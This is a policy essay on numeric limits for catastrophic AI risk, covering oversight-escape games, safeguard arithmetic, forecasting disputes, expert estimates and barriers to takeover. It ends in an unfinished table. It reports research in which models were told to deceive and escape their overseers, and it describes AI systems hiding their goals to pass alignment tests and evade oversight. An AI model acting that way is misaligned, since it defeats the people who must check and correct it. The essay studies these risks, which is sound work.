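| Game | Oversight succeeds | Oversight fails |
|---|---|---|
| Mafia | 13.5% | 86.5% |
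| Debate | 51.7% | 48.3% |
| Backdoor Code | 10.0% | 90.0% |
| Wargames | 9.4% | 90.6% |

Tegmark's 90% matches the failure rates in the last two games. Reading it as the chance of losing control of a superintelligence requires assuming that those two games are the realistic ones, that 400 points is the right gap, that the fitted lines continue beyond the models tested, that one failure of oversight is permanent, and that the AI would try to escape. The researchers instructed their Houdinis to deceive, so the results don't measure how often a model would try without being told to.

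The games are also crude. A judge in Debate would be right half the time by guessing, so 51.7% is barely better than chance. In Wargames, more capable Houdinis did little better than weaker ones, and a language model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, narrated the story and judged whether Houdini had escaped. Engels and colleagues acknowledge that role-playing an escape is very different from escaping. They leave an estimate of the Compton constant to future work with more realistic tests, a more modest position than the one Tegmark has taken in public.

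Their treatment of time is more useful. The Compton constant gives the risk of one attempt at oversight, and each new generation of AI would require another attempt. With a new generation every year and a 1% chance of failure each time, the chance of having kept control falls to 50% after about 69 years. Even a company with a low Compton constant would have to account for repeated attempts before comparing it with Russell's yearly limit.

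### Turning a limit into a required safeguard

Someone deciding whether to release a model needs a limit stated in terms that testers can measure. *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (Campos, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025), from the French non-profit SaferAI, shows how to set one. It starts with a risk tolerance and a measured capability, then derives the minimum strength of the safeguards. Any two of these determine the third. In the paper's invented example, a model that scores 60% on Cybench, a set of hacking tasks, needs a specified level of security to keep the chance of $500 million in damage below 1% per year.

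The arithmetic is simple if one treats safeguards as blocking a fixed share of the risk. Let c be the yearly probability of the harm without safeguards, s the share that the safeguards prevent, and T the tolerance. The developer then needs

c × (1 − s) ≤ T.

Suppose experts judge that a model with a certain hacking score would create a 20% yearly chance of such an attack if it had no safeguards. With a tolerance of 1%, the safeguards must prevent at least 95% of the risk. If the next model doubles the unprotected risk to 40%, its safeguards must prevent at least 97.5%. A company whose best safeguards prevent only 90% of the risk would have to halt development until it had better ones. Under Russell's limit, a system with an unprotected takeover risk of 1% per year would need safeguards that fail no more than once in a million times.

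The hard part is finding c. Campos and colleagues suggest asking experts which hacking tasks a model would have to complete before it raised a criminal gang's chance of planting malware in a large company by ten percentage points, then using those tasks as the test. They concede that linking capabilities to risks remains difficult. Their sample tolerances are far looser than Russell's, and one permits up to a 10% chance per year that a language model enables someone to damage critical infrastructure.

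They would prefer regulators to set the tolerance through a democratic process, as the Federal Aviation Administration does when it limits catastrophic aircraft failures to one per billion flight hours. Until then, developers would publish their own. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), a review of company policies, gave one developer a score of 0% on whether it stated its tolerance in numbers.

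SaferAI's scheme also has a screening rule. Developers may leave a known risk out of their assessment only if scientists agree that it is negligible or does not apply to the model, and must document why. Developers could not currently screen out takeover, because researchers disagree about it.

### Should the number decide?

Koessler and colleagues support numeric limits but don't think a limit alone should settle a decision. Much of their case concerns how companies behave. If a firm sets its limit before estimating the risk, it can't choose a limit to fit the estimate. A limit also ties the estimate to a decision, so managers can't ignore a worrying result.

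A limit on expected deaths or damage also applies directly to the harm the public cares about, whereas a capability threshold may track an ability that turns out to be harmless. The limit puts biological and cyber risks in the same units, which helps a company spend its safety budget where it prevents the most harm. Developers choose their own safeguards, so regulators do not have to write today's methods into law and can expect better ones to replace them.

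But the estimates are poor. There have been few incidents to learn from, and researchers have little understanding of why models fail. Companies know their models, while governments hold the intelligence on would-be attackers, so neither has all the necessary information. Fixing the limit in advance removes the temptation to adjust it later, but a strict limit gives companies more reason to exploit this uncertainty by producing low estimates. Koessler and colleagues suggest using outside assessors and having different people estimate each stage of an attack. That would help, but contractors at American nuclear sites skewed their estimates even when they had only four factors to multiply.

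They also address the objection that AI, like electricity, has too many uses for its maker to answer for all of them. They reply that regulators can specify which harms count, perhaps starting with large single events where no other company is involved between the developer and the harm. For misuse, they would usually count only the risk that AI adds to what already exists. But if each company treats its competitors' models as part of the existing risk, each can use its competitors' recklessness to excuse its own.

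Setting the limit means weighing lives against scientific progress, and people will disagree about how to do that. But companies already make this choice, without stating it, each time they release a model.

They recommend using the limit to guide decisions indirectly. A company would define its risk threshold, estimate the level of ability at which a model would exceed it, and set its capability thresholds accordingly. It would then base its decisions mainly on tests of the model's abilities, because such tests are more reliable than estimates of risk. Even a clear breach of the risk threshold might only oblige the company to notify its board or the regulator, or to commission further tests. The company could keep a capability threshold that looked too lax given the risk estimates, provided the benefits were large or it had good reason to distrust the estimates. Decisions would rely more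 on the estimates as they improved.

This was sensible advice in 2024, but it helps less now that many models have crossed their developers' thresholds, because judging the safeguards requires estimating risk again. Koessler and colleagues also disagree with Russell, since they would give the limit less weight when the risk estimate is unreliable, while he would conclude that the developer has failed to meet the limit.

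### Could a developer supply the proof?

Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues (2025), in *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management*, compared five older industries: nuclear power, aviation, cybersecurity, finance and submarine operations. All five combine probability estimates for ordinary risks with deterministic guarantees against unacceptable events. A deterministic guarantee shows that a design will withstand a specified condition, however often that condition arises. For example, a flood wall might be shown to hold against a given height of water.

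Touzet and colleagues propose the same combination for AI. In one version, developers would map the paths from a hazard to a harm and estimate the probability of each, independent experts would audit the work, and regulators would compare the results with limits set beforehand. The most severe risks would also need hard guarantees, which developers cannot yet give. Engineers design a reactor part by part, but developers produce an AI model by adjusting billions of numbers to fit data, and they have no blueprint from which to work out what it will do. Touzet and colleagues therefore call for research into AI systems that can be proved safe.

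*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024) describes three things such a proof would need: a world model, a safety specification and a verifier. The world model describes mathematically how the system's surroundings respond to it. The specification states what must not happen, and the verifier checks that the system satisfies the specification within the world model. For an AI that controls the valves on a chemical tank, the world model would be a set of equations for pressure, and the specification would be a maximum pressure. The verifier would check a proof that no command the AI can issue would push the pressure above the maximum, or compute an upper bound on the probability of that happening. A regulator could compare that bound directly with Russell's limit.

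But the proof covers only what the world model contains. If a worker can open the valve by hand and the equations leave workers out, the tank can burst even if the proof is flawless. To rule out takeover, the model would have to include whatever a very capable system could affect, such as computer networks, markets and the people it talks to.

Supporters reply that the world model need not be complete. How much detail it needs depends on the specification and on where the system will work. When modellers are unsure, they can overstate the possible effects. For example, they could assume that the worker may open the valve at any moment, and then prove that the tank survives anyway. Engineers bounded the danger from falling satellites in a similar way.

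That is a good answer for a system with a narrow job, but a much weaker one for a general assistant that talks to millions of people. To be truly cautious, we would have to assume that some message might persuade some reader to do almost anything, and no assistant could pass under that assumption. A milder assumption would let an assistant pass, but the guarantee would then depend on a guess about psychology.

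Russell himself says that "safe" is hard to define for AI. For an aircraft, it largely means not touching the ground unless the pilot intends it, but a general-purpose AI system can do harm in countless ways. He instead proposes "behavioral red lines" that would forbid AI systems to copy themselves without permission, impersonate humans or advise terrorists on biological weapons. These are easier to specify than "no takeover". But Russell told Handelsblatt that rules are effective only if complying with them necessarily reduces the risk to an acceptable level. His red lines do not obviously pass that test, because an AI system might gain lasting control without copying itself or pretending to be human.

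### A limit nobody can yet meet

Campos and colleagues surveyed the field in early 2025 and found no method that gave high assurance of safety for large language models. At the end of that year, Russell complained that companies still had no proof to offer. A limit that nobody can show they meet may seem pointless.

The best argument for making developers prove that they meet a numeric limit is that they should bear the consequences of not knowing whether a system is safe. If a regulator has to prove that a system is dangerous before stopping it, every gap in the evidence favours release, and the developer has little reason to look for evidence of danger. Requiring the developer to prove safety makes those gaps count against release, which gives it a strong reason to pay for the research that would close them. The developer is also better placed to do that research, since it built the system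 and can inspect it. If it doesn't know how to show that the system is safe, it may not proceed.

Nuclear screening already works this way, since a hazard stays in the analysis until someone justifies dropping it. Russell adds that a mistake with a system more powerful than people could be permanent. He compares the situation to the whole world boarding an untested plane that will never land, and he would not let anyone board until they were sure everyone involved had done their job.

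The limit would not stop all AI. Developers of chess programs and many other specialised tools could meet any of these numbers with an inability argument. Russell points out that the protein-folding models behind a 2024 Nobel Prize have little to do with general-purpose AI. The burden of proof would become heavy once a developer could no longer argue that its model is too weak to do the harm.

For systems beyond that point, the rule could work as a ban. Russell denies that he wants one. He thinks researchers can make superintelligent AI safe, but only by a difficult route that companies are not taking. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute see no such route. If they are right, no developer of superintelligence will ever meet the limit, and supporters of the rule would have to justify a permanent ban, including the loss of any cures and discoveries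 the banned systems would have produced. The rule does not account for those losses, because it tests only whether the developer has proved safety.

Even if a regulator would refuse approval for lack of proof, a numeric limit is useful because it rules out weak evidence. A company could call a model "safe enough" after a few months of testing without an accident, but it could hardly claim on that basis to have shown a risk of 10⁻⁸ per year. Companies may, however, learn to get the required number from unsupported assumptions. A developer could list eight safeguards, assume that each fails one time in ten and independently of the others, and multiply the probabilities to get 10⁻⁸. Placing the burden of proof on developers protects the public only if the regulator can recognise that such a calculation proves nothing.

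## The case that no such number can be verified

A regulator who receives a calculation putting the risk of AI takeover at 10⁻⁸ per year must decide whether to believe it. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, the Princeton computer scientists who call AI a normal technology, think nobody has good grounds for believing any such figure. They wrote *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024) to oppose restrictions on AI that rest on high estimates of extinction risk, but most of their reasons apply just as well to very low estimates.

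### Data, theory and judgement

A forecaster who wants to convince a sceptic can point to how often similar things have happened. Car insurers estimate a driver's risk from the accidents of similar drivers, whom statisticians call a reference class. Choosing the class always takes some judgement, but for car accidents a different choice might change the estimate by only 20% or so, a difference insurers can tolerate. People have proposed animal extinctions, the industrial revolution and accidents with mass deaths as reference classes for human extinction caused by AI. None of these shows how likely someone is to build superintelligent AI or lose control of it, and those are the main sources of uncertainty.

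Theory can sometimes replace data. A poker player can calculate the odds of drawing a flush without having watched a game, because the contents of the deck are known. Some researchers have tried something similar for AI by assuming that a machine as capable as a human needs about as much computation as a brain. That requires a shaky guess about how much computation a brain does, and even a correct figure would give no information about whether people would stay in control.

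Asteroids are an exception among threats to human survival because scientists have both data and theory. They have observed thousands of small impacts and can model how the frequency of impacts falls as their energy rises, so they can extrapolate to impacts far larger than any on record. They can also use data from nuclear weapons tests and some physics to estimate how large an impact would have to be to darken the sky with dust and ruin agriculture worldwide. Small AI accidents are also common, but nobody has found a law that connects how often chatbots misbehave with how often AI systems would take over.

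That leaves personal judgement, which Narayanan and Kapoor call "feelings dressed up as numbers". In a 2022 forecasting tournament, the higher estimates from AI experts were at least 100 times the lower ones from trained forecasters, even after the participants had spent months trying to persuade one another. Their written reasons were mostly ordinary speculation. One was that an AI might cool the planet because computers run faster in the cold, and accidentally wipe out humanity.

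Narayanan and Kapoor object to governments relying on probability forecasts for unique events. They think a state should not limit people's freedom because of a controversial belief that reasonable people can reject, so it needs a justification it can explain to the public. They do not object in principle to making such forecasts, and they think private companies may find them helpful.

### How long it takes to expose a bad forecaster

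A forecaster with an excellent record might deserve trust without giving reasons, but skill at one kind of question may not carry over to another. If someone who had called many elections correctly announced that aliens would land next year, few people would prepare.

Another difficulty is mathematical and depends on how people grade forecasts. The logarithmic score is the natural logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to what happened, and a score closer to zero is better. The Brier score is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't, and a lower score is better.

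| Forecast | Log score if it happens | Log score if it doesn't | Brier score if it happens | Brier score if it doesn't |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | −0.69 | −0.69 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 1% | −4.61 | −0.01 | 0.98 | 0.0001 |
| One in a million | −13.82 | −0.000001 | 0.999998 | 10⁻¹² |

If the event doesn't happen, forecasts of 1% and one in a million get almost the same score. Under the Brier score, their scores are close even if the event happens.

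Narayanan and Kapoor imagine two forecasters, F and G, who work on different sets of events. In both sets, the true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and both forecasters know them. F always reports the true probability. G does the same but never goes below 1%, so G gives a one-in-a-million event a probability of 1%. F is the better forecaster, and the problem is how many forecasts it would take to tell this from their scores.

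G is wrong about only one event in a hundred, and never by more than one percentage point. Averaged over all events, F's lead is therefore on the order of 0.0001 under the logarithmic score and 0.000001 under the Brier score. Luck has a much larger effect, since even a perfect forecaster can't know whether an event with a 30% probability will happen. After N forecasts, luck typically shifts the average score by about

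√(0.1 / N).

With a hundred million forecasts, this is about 0.00003, which is small enough to detect F's lead under the logarithmic score. Detecting F's lead under the Brier score takes on the order of a trillion forecasts.

These numbers are so large partly because F and G answer different questions, and either may get the luckier set. If both answered the same questions, most of the luck would cancel out, and roughly a hundred thousand forecasts would be enough. That is still far more than a person makes in a lifetime. A floor of 1% is also very high by nuclear standards. If G's floor were one in 10,000, F and G would need about a billion shared questions.

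The example is meant to show that people who exaggerate rare dangers can do so without being found out. Someone who claims that a risk is one in a million can be wrong and go undetected in much the same way. The logarithmic score penalizes a low forecast severely, and a forecast of zero infinitely, but only if the event happens. Someone who says one in a million about events whose true probability is one in 10,000 will make about 10,000 forecasts, on average, before one of the events happens. If the event is AI takeover, it will come too late for anyone to learn from the error.

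### Who gains from a low number

Narayanan and Kapoor suspect that published estimates are too high. People often become AI researchers because they believe AI can change the world, and the forecasting community overlaps with groups that worry about extinction. Because a low forecast that turns out wrong carries a heavy penalty, an unsure forecaster also has a reason to choose the high end of the plausible range.

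A developer facing a numeric limit has the opposite incentive, as Koessler and colleagues warned. Its estimate can come out too low even if nobody lies. Suppose five honest consultants estimate the same risk, and each is typically too high or too low by a factor of about ten. If the developer submits the lowest estimate, that figure will usually be more than ten times too low. The developer could get a similar result by asking for revisions whenever an estimate exceeds the limit and accepting the first one below it.

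Companies in other industries are also tempted to underestimate risks, but their errors show up sooner. An insurer that underestimates flood damage loses money when the floods come. An AI developer whose estimate of takeover risk is a thousand times too low might see nothing unusual for years, and could cite those years as support for the estimate.

Developers may also keep quiet about dangers they discover. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, September 2026) reports on a workshop where 22 experts discussed how to estimate AI risks. Participants pointed out that a company could face legal trouble if it disclosed a way its system might cause harm before it had a fix. They suggested legal protection for good-faith disclosures, and they wanted a company's risk model to be audited only by outside bodies that don't also sell it services. These measures would help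 with concealment and conflicts of interest, but an independent auditor would have no more data on AI takeovers than the company does.

### What risk modellers can and cannot check

Supporters of numeric limits often cite aviation and nuclear power as models. In 2025 the OECD and Britain's AI Security Institute brought people from both industries together with AI developers and regulators. The OECD's account of the meeting, *Insights from the AI Action Summit*, includes a section headed "Beware the analogy". Some participants pointed out that AI has few past incidents, that general-purpose AI has many uses, and that frontier systems are new and keep changing. Others replied that nuclear power was also new when people first discussed thresholds for it.

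The history of nuclear power gives this reply some support. The Reactor Safety Study of 1975 was the first large attempt to calculate the probability of a reactor disaster from the probabilities of smaller failures. The NRC partly rejected its findings in 1979. But the study had found that seemingly minor faults contributed more to the risk than the dramatic failures regulators had concentrated on, and a series of such faults damaged the reactor at Three Mile Island that same year. Its numbers helped people find weak points well before regulators could rely on such numbers to decide whether a reactor was safe enough. Reactors were also easier to model than AI is, because engineers could specify in advance most of the ways a reactor might fail.

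AI risk modelling in 2026 is at a similarly early stage. The most developed work covers cyberattacks. Modellers estimate how often attackers complete each step of an attack without AI, ask experts how much AI would help, and use both in many simulations to estimate a range for yearly damage.

Modellers usually validate such a model by comparing its predictions with what happened, as insurers compare flood models with flood records. Jackson and colleagues conclude that nobody can do this for catastrophic AI risks, because the catastrophes have not happened and near misses are poorly documented. Even for cyberattacks, reports of damage vary widely, and incident records often omit whether the attacker used AI. As more attackers use AI, modellers will also lose the baseline of attacks carried out without it.

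Modellers can still check parts of a risk model. For instance, they can use a randomized trial in which only some novice hackers get access to an AI model, and compare the difference in success between the two groups with what the experts predicted. They can also vary each input to see which ones change the result, and keep a list of assumptions to revisit when new evidence arrives. These checks can expose a bad risk model, but one that passes them may still be far from the truth.

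Two of the weaknesses that Jackson and colleagues describe tend to make estimates too low. Modellers can study only some of the ways a catastrophe might happen, so many current models give roughly a lower bound on the total risk, but a regulator enforcing a limit needs an upper bound. Most models also treat the steps of an attack as independent, although an AI that is good at writing malware is probably good at evading detection too. If two steps each succeed 10% of the time, an attacker completes both 1% of the time when the steps are independent, but up to 10% when success at one guarantees success at the other. Modelling these links is hard because a model with ten inputs has 45 pairs to consider.

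More effort will not solve every problem of this kind. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026), from Oxford's AI Governance Initiative, distinguishes failures to carry out agreed methods from problems where scientists lack consensus or established methods don't fit. A regulator can order companies to correct the failures, but it can't make scientists agree.

The workshop's findings suggest that the risk of misuse is easier to estimate than the risk of loss of control. Researchers can run trials with hackers, and criminals leave some evidence. Loss of control has no historical analogues to help modellers list the possible routes to disaster, let alone estimate how likely each one is.

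### Are rough numbers better than none?

Defenders of forecasting reply that people who reject numbers still make forecasts, only vaguer ones. Calling a risk "negligible" is a prediction, but one reader may take it to mean one in a thousand and another one in a billion. Numbers also help people find out why they disagree. Suppose a sceptic gives a 1% chance to an AI-assisted cyberattack that shuts down the American power grid for a day, and a worried colleague gives it 80%. If the attack happened, the sceptic would have much more to rethink than the colleague.

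They add that governments already have to judge risks with hardly any precedent, such as nuclear escalation. Users of the forecasting site Metaculus collectively put the chance of a Russian invasion of Ukraine at 34% in mid-December 2021 and at 70% by 11 February 2022, about two weeks before the invasion began. Some commentators were still writing that it would not happen.

Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that numbers improve communication as much as this suggests. They cite Lina Khan, then head of the US Federal Trade Commission, who described a 15% estimate of AI doom as optimistic. They think an optimist's figure would be about a thousand times lower. That would be roughly 0.015%, or about 1.5 × 10⁻⁶ per year if it covered a century, which is still slightly above the cutoff for older American reactors.

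Rough forecasts can be useful, as the defenders say, and Narayanan and Kapoor support forecasting AI's economic effects and its progress on tests, where results arrive soon enough to check the forecasts. But the Ukraine example involves probabilities of 34% and 70%, and the outcomes of a few dozen similar questions are enough to distinguish them. Screening requires distinguishing 10⁻⁴ from 10⁻⁷, and the defence doesn't show that forecasters can do that.

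### Ignorance does not justify screening

A reader commenting on Narayanan and Kapoor's essay objected that uncertainty "cuts both ways", because if nobody can estimate the risk, nobody can be confident that restrictions are unnecessary either. The essay says that restrictions are unnecessary and would probably increase the danger. One can argue that a policy makes a risk worse without knowing how large the risk is. But *AI as Normal Technology*, which the two wrote and the Knight First Amendment Institute published in 2025, says that the consequences of AI policies are uncertain in direction as well as size. That makes Narayanan and Kapoor's confidence about restrictions hard to defend.

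*AI as Normal Technology* calls catastrophic misalignment, in which an AI system pursues harmful aims its developers did not intend, a "speculative" risk, meaning that the true risk may be zero and that further research could settle whether it is. The paper's example is the asteroid YR4. In early 2025, astronomers gave it about a 2% chance of hitting the Earth in 2032, and further measurements then resolved the uncertainty. The paper contrasts this with the risk of nuclear war, which stays uncertain however much anyone studies it.

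The AI Futures Project, a group that expects very rapid AI progress, disputes this distinction in *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* (2025). It argues that the two risks differ only in degree, because forecasters also disagree about nuclear war, in one case by a factor of ten. It also compares the label "speculative" to the reasoning of people who played down Covid in early March 2020 because a global pandemic still depended on unproven assumptions. In its view, they mistakenly assumed that when you are uncertain enough, "you should act as if you're certain that it's safe."

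The Covid comparison is somewhat unfair, since pandemics had happened before and AI takeover has not. But the asteroid example counts against ignoring speculative risks, because astronomers kept measuring YR4 until they knew its risk, even though that risk might have been zero.

A screening cutoff is useful only if somebody can show that the probability lies below it. If Narayanan and Kapoor are right, neither a developer who calculates 10⁻⁸ nor a sceptic who guesses 10⁻⁹ to leave takeover out of the analysis can show that. Their argument rules out screening by probability as firmly as enforcing Russell's limit. It doesn't affect inability arguments, which don't depend on a probability.

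Narayanan and Kapoor disagree with Russell mainly about what should happen when nobody can supply the number. They put the burden of proof on those who want restrictions, which lets developers proceed, while Russell puts it on developers, who may not proceed until they meet it. Either rule can be defended, but choosing the first does not show that the risk is negligible.

### Policies that do not need the number

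Narayanan and Kapoor want governments to choose policies that make sense across a wide range of risk estimates and would be worth having even if the risk were negligible. Their examples in *AI as Normal Technology* include research on AI risks, early warning systems, mandatory incident reporting and whistleblower protection. They call this approach resilience, meaning preparation that reduces the damage from shocks nobody predicted. *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* contrasts it with "the false comfort of prediction".

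Their more recent essay, *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* (2026), applies the idea to misuse. For biology, they propose screening orders for synthetic DNA more carefully, tracking access to dangerous materials and paying trusted experts to look for gaps. These steps help whether or not the attacker uses AI. For cyberattacks, they propose helping hospitals, schools and power grid operators find their weaknesses before attackers do. They argue that restricting powerful models gains only a few months before freely available ones catch up, and that governments should use that time to build defences.

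This is a sensible programme for misuse, where defenders can work on several stages of an attack, but it offers less against takeover. The AI Futures Project notes that defensive AI is no help if the defender's systems are also misaligned. Narayanan and Kapoor also support some measures that fail their own test of working across the whole range of estimates. For example, they would promote open releases of AI models, while conceding that this could make a superintelligent system harder to control. They recommend proceeding cautiously and being ready to change course, which assumes that a warning would come in time.

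An article in Lawfare describes another way to decide without reliable probabilities, called maximin, which is to choose the policy whose worst outcome is least bad. Under this rule, uncertainty about a catastrophe can justify regulation. But the article applies the rule only where the risk is "nontrivial", and deciding that takes at least a rough judgement of the risk's probability.

The same problem limits policies chosen because they are worthwhile even at negligible risk. Incident reporting costs so little that it is justified even if the chance of takeover is one in a billion per year. At one in a hundred, it would still be worth having but far from enough, and a government can't decide how much more to do without some idea of which figure is closer to the truth.

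## The case that the risk is above any cutoff and must be weighed openly

Some people think governments already have a good enough idea of how likely AI catastrophe is. Forecasters' published estimates differ by large factors, but nearly all are hundreds or thousands of times higher than a nuclear screening cutoff. On this view, the risk is too large to screen out, and people should decide openly whether AI's benefits justify taking it.

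### What forecasters estimate

The Forecasting Research Institute has collected many of the figures. It ran the 2022 tournament in which AI experts and superforecasters (people with excellent forecasting records) failed to persuade one another. *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports the institute's May and June 2026 survey of a standing panel of AI experts. *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) describes how the institute put similar questions to four leading AI models in September and took the median of their answers.

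| Date | Who | Catastrophe | Forecast | Average per year | Multiple of 10⁻⁶ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | Superforecasters | AI causes over 10% of people to die within five years | 2.1% by 2100 | 3 × 10⁻⁴ | 300 |
| 2022 | AI experts | The same | 12% by 2100 | 1.6 × 10⁻³ | 1,600 |
| May–June 2026 | AI experts | The same | 0.3% by 2030 | 7 × 10⁻⁴ | 700 |
| May–June 2026 | AI experts | The same | 2% by 2050 | 8 × 10⁻⁴ | 800 |
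| September 2026 | Four AI models | An event with AI as its immediate cause kills at least 10% of people | 0.01% within 12 months | 1 × 10⁻⁴ | 100 |
| September 2026 | Four AI models | The same | 0.47% by the end of 2030 | 1.1 × 10⁻³ | 1,100 |
| September 2026 | Four AI models | The same | 6% by the end of 2050 | 2.5 × 10⁻³ | 2,500 |

The yearly averages spread each forecast evenly over its period. The lowest is the AI models' 0.01% for the next 12 months, and even that is 100 times the cutoff of 10⁻⁶ for older American reactors. It is 1,000 times a cutoff of 10⁻⁷ and 10,000 times the 10⁻⁸ that applies at Yucca Mountain. A tenth of humanity is about 800 million people, so a 0.01% chance of losing them in a year means 80,000 expected deaths.

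The forecast risk rises over time, which the averages don't show. The AI models' forecasts assign 0.01% to the first year and the other 0.46% to the following three years or so. That is about 0.14% per year, fourteen times the first year's figure. A regulator who considered only the coming year would miss most of the risk these models forecast by 2030.

The forecast risk stays above the cutoffs even if AI progress stalls. If AI in 2030 is still only a capable assistant to human workers, the median expert on the Forecasting Research Institute's panel puts the chance of catastrophe by then at 0.08%, about 180 times the loosest cutoff. If AI by then matches or surpasses the best humans at both mental and physical work, the figure is 1%. Rapid progress also raises the forecast chance of catastrophe by 2050 from 1% to 5%, and by 2100 from 2% to 10%.

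How much weight the AI models' forecasts deserve is debatable. In July 2026 one model matched superforecasters on the institute's benchmark, but a benchmark can only use questions whose answers become known. The models were presumably also trained on human forecasters' views about AI risk, so they are not an independent check. Their forecasts for 2050 also vary, from 1.5% (Claude Opus 5) to 7.5% (GPT-6 Astra), though even the lowest is about 600 times the loosest cutoff.

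These forecasts do not prove that the risk is above a cutoff, since Narayanan and Kapoor's doubts about such numbers apply to them too. A median also hides any expert who thinks the true figure is one in a hundred million. But nobody could justify dropping a nuclear hazard from consideration on the basis of an expert median hundreds of times above the cutoff. The panel's 2030 forecast would have to be about 700 times too high for the true risk to be below 10⁻⁶ per year.

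### Catastrophes that kill fewer people

Mass-casualty misuse could kill far fewer than a tenth of humanity, and forecasters give smaller events much higher probabilities. The same expert panel gave a 62% chance that an AI-driven event will kill at least 50 people or do $100 billion in damage by the end of 2050, an average of about 4% per year. Superforecasters said 70%, and members of the public said 35%. The experts gave even odds that such an event, if it happens, will come by 2035.

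Saeri, Westerman and colleagues (2026) used a higher threshold. In late 2025 they questioned 272 experts over three rounds about 24 kinds of AI risk, including weapons, cyberattacks and false information. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* reports that the experts judged 18 of the 24 to each have a more than 10% chance of catastrophic results, such as more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses, between 2025 and 2030 if society carried on as usual.

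These figures are less alarming than they look, because financial losses alone can meet either threshold. The panel's threshold is 50 deaths or $100 billion in losses, and Saeri and colleagues' is a million deaths or $100 billion in losses. A cyberattack that cost companies $100 billion and killed nobody would count in both. The panel's forecasters most often expected the harm to come from AI errors in critical infrastructure and from cyberattacks, and they ranked deliberate use of AI as a weapon well below those. The forecasts are good evidence that AI will probably do serious damage, but they provide little evidence about mass killing.

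Forecasts of epidemics bear more directly on misuse. In a 2025 study by the Forecasting Research Institute, the median biosecurity expert put the chance of a human-caused epidemic killing more than 100,000 people at 0.3% per year. The median estimate rose to 1.5% if AI models could match a top team of virologists at solving laboratory problems. This increase of 1.2 percentage points is about 12,000 times the loosest cutoff. With safeguards on AI models and mandatory screening of orders for synthetic DNA, the estimate fell to 0.4%. The experts therefore thought most of the added risk was preventable, which is a good reason to keep it in the analysis.

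### Four barriers against disaster

One can also estimate the risk by breaking it into parts. The philosophers Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, in *AI Survival Stories*, ask what would have to go right for humanity to survive. They describe four barriers, any one of which would be enough:

- Technical plateau: scientific obstacles keep AI from becoming extremely powerful.
- Cultural plateau: humanity bans the research that would make it so.
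- Alignment: extremely powerful AI exists, but its goals keep it from destroying humanity.
- Oversight: people reliably detect and disable any system that has such a goal.

Humanity is destroyed only if all four fail. The probability is therefore

P = f₁ × f₂ × f₃ × f₄

where each f is the chance that a barrier fails once the earlier ones have failed. By destruction they mean extinction, a drastic and lasting fall in population, or a loss of people's ability to control their own lives. They leave out AI systems that hold political power but let people live much as they like, so some forms of takeover would not count.

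If each of the four barriers has a 90% chance of holding, the probability of destruction is 0.1⁴, or one in 10,000. If each has a 50% chance, the probability is 6.25%, and if each has a 10% chance, it is about 66%. Small disagreements about each barrier grow large when multiplied, which helps explain why informed people can differ so much about the overall risk.

The optimist's one in 10,000 comes closer to a screening cutoff than any forecast in the table. Cappelen and colleagues consider a period of a few thousand years. Spread evenly over 2,000 years, the risk would be 5 × 10⁻⁸ per year. But the danger would probably be concentrated in the period when people first build extremely powerful systems. If that period lasted a century, the risk would average 10⁻⁶ per year, exactly at the cutoff for older American reactors. If it lasted a decade, the average would be ten times higher.

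An optimist who wants to screen out AI catastrophe must therefore defend the 90% figure for every barrier, and Cappelen and colleagues think that is unreasonable. Enormous amounts of money and talent are going into making AI more powerful. A ban would need worldwide agreement, although each country and company would gain by breaking it. AI systems might compete with people for resources, or resist human plans to control them. Oversight has to become more reliable as systems grow more powerful, but there are limits to how reliable people can make it. Cappelen and colleagues conclude that the risk is significant, "for example at least 5%".

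That conclusion depends on their judgement of the barriers, since the formula alone could give almost any number. It also depends on which barriers they list. They acknowledge there may be other ways to survive, and a fifth barrier with a 90% chance of holding would cut any total tenfold. Their better point is that a sceptic who calls catastrophe far-fetched is relying on at least one barrier, and ought to say which one and why it will hold.

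### When barriers fail together

The optimist's arithmetic is easy to misuse because people usually estimate each barrier's chance of failing separately. As with the steps of an attack, multiplying these separate estimates is correct only if the barriers fail independently. If all four always failed together, the risk would be 10%, the same as with one barrier, instead of 0.01%.

Partial dependence is nearly as damaging. Suppose there is a 2% chance of some development that defeats all four barriers at once, such as a sudden leap in AI capability before anyone has prepared. If the barriers are otherwise independent and each still holds 90% of the time overall, the probability of destruction is just over 2%, about 200 times the optimist's figure. Almost all of the risk comes from the shared cause, so adding barriers that the same leap would defeat hardly helps.

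Such shared causes are easy to find. An AI system that can hide its goals could pass alignment tests and also escape oversight. A race between countries makes a ban less likely and leaves less time for work on alignment.

When one barrier works, it can also make another more likely to fail. Cappelen and colleagues imagine an AI system in 2030 that could destroy a small city. Safety technology stops it, so nobody is frightened into banning further research. By 2040 a stronger system gets past the same technology and destroys humanity. On the other hand, an accident that people survive might make a ban more likely. Nobody knows which effect would be larger, so it is hardly cautious to assume that the barriers are independent.

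A different statistical argument lowers the estimate. *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk*, a 2022 contest essay, uses a survey in which 42 people estimated how likely each step leading to catastrophe from out-of-control AI was. Multiplying their average answers gives about 19%, assuming someone builds AI with general human-level abilities. The essay gets about 1.6% by accounting for the uncertainty in each step.

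For example, suppose catastrophe requires three steps, and each step's true probability is equally likely to be 10% or 90%, independently of the others. The average risk is 12.5%, but there is a 50% chance that at least two steps are unlikely, which puts the risk below 1%. The high average comes mainly from the one-in-eight chance that all three steps are likely, which makes the risk 73%.

So the world may well be safer than the average suggests. But a decision about expected deaths should use the average, because it includes the case where things are very bad. The essay's figure doesn't justify screening the risk out either. Spread over a century, 1.6% is 1.6 × 10⁻⁴ per year, and the essay itself denies that the risk is negligible.

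### What Anthropic says about its own models

Anthropic publishes some of the most detailed risk assessments of any AI developer, but it gives its overall ratings in words. Its first two *Risk Reports* under its current safety policy (February and August 2026) both cover four kinds of catastrophic risk.

| Risk | February 2026 | August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
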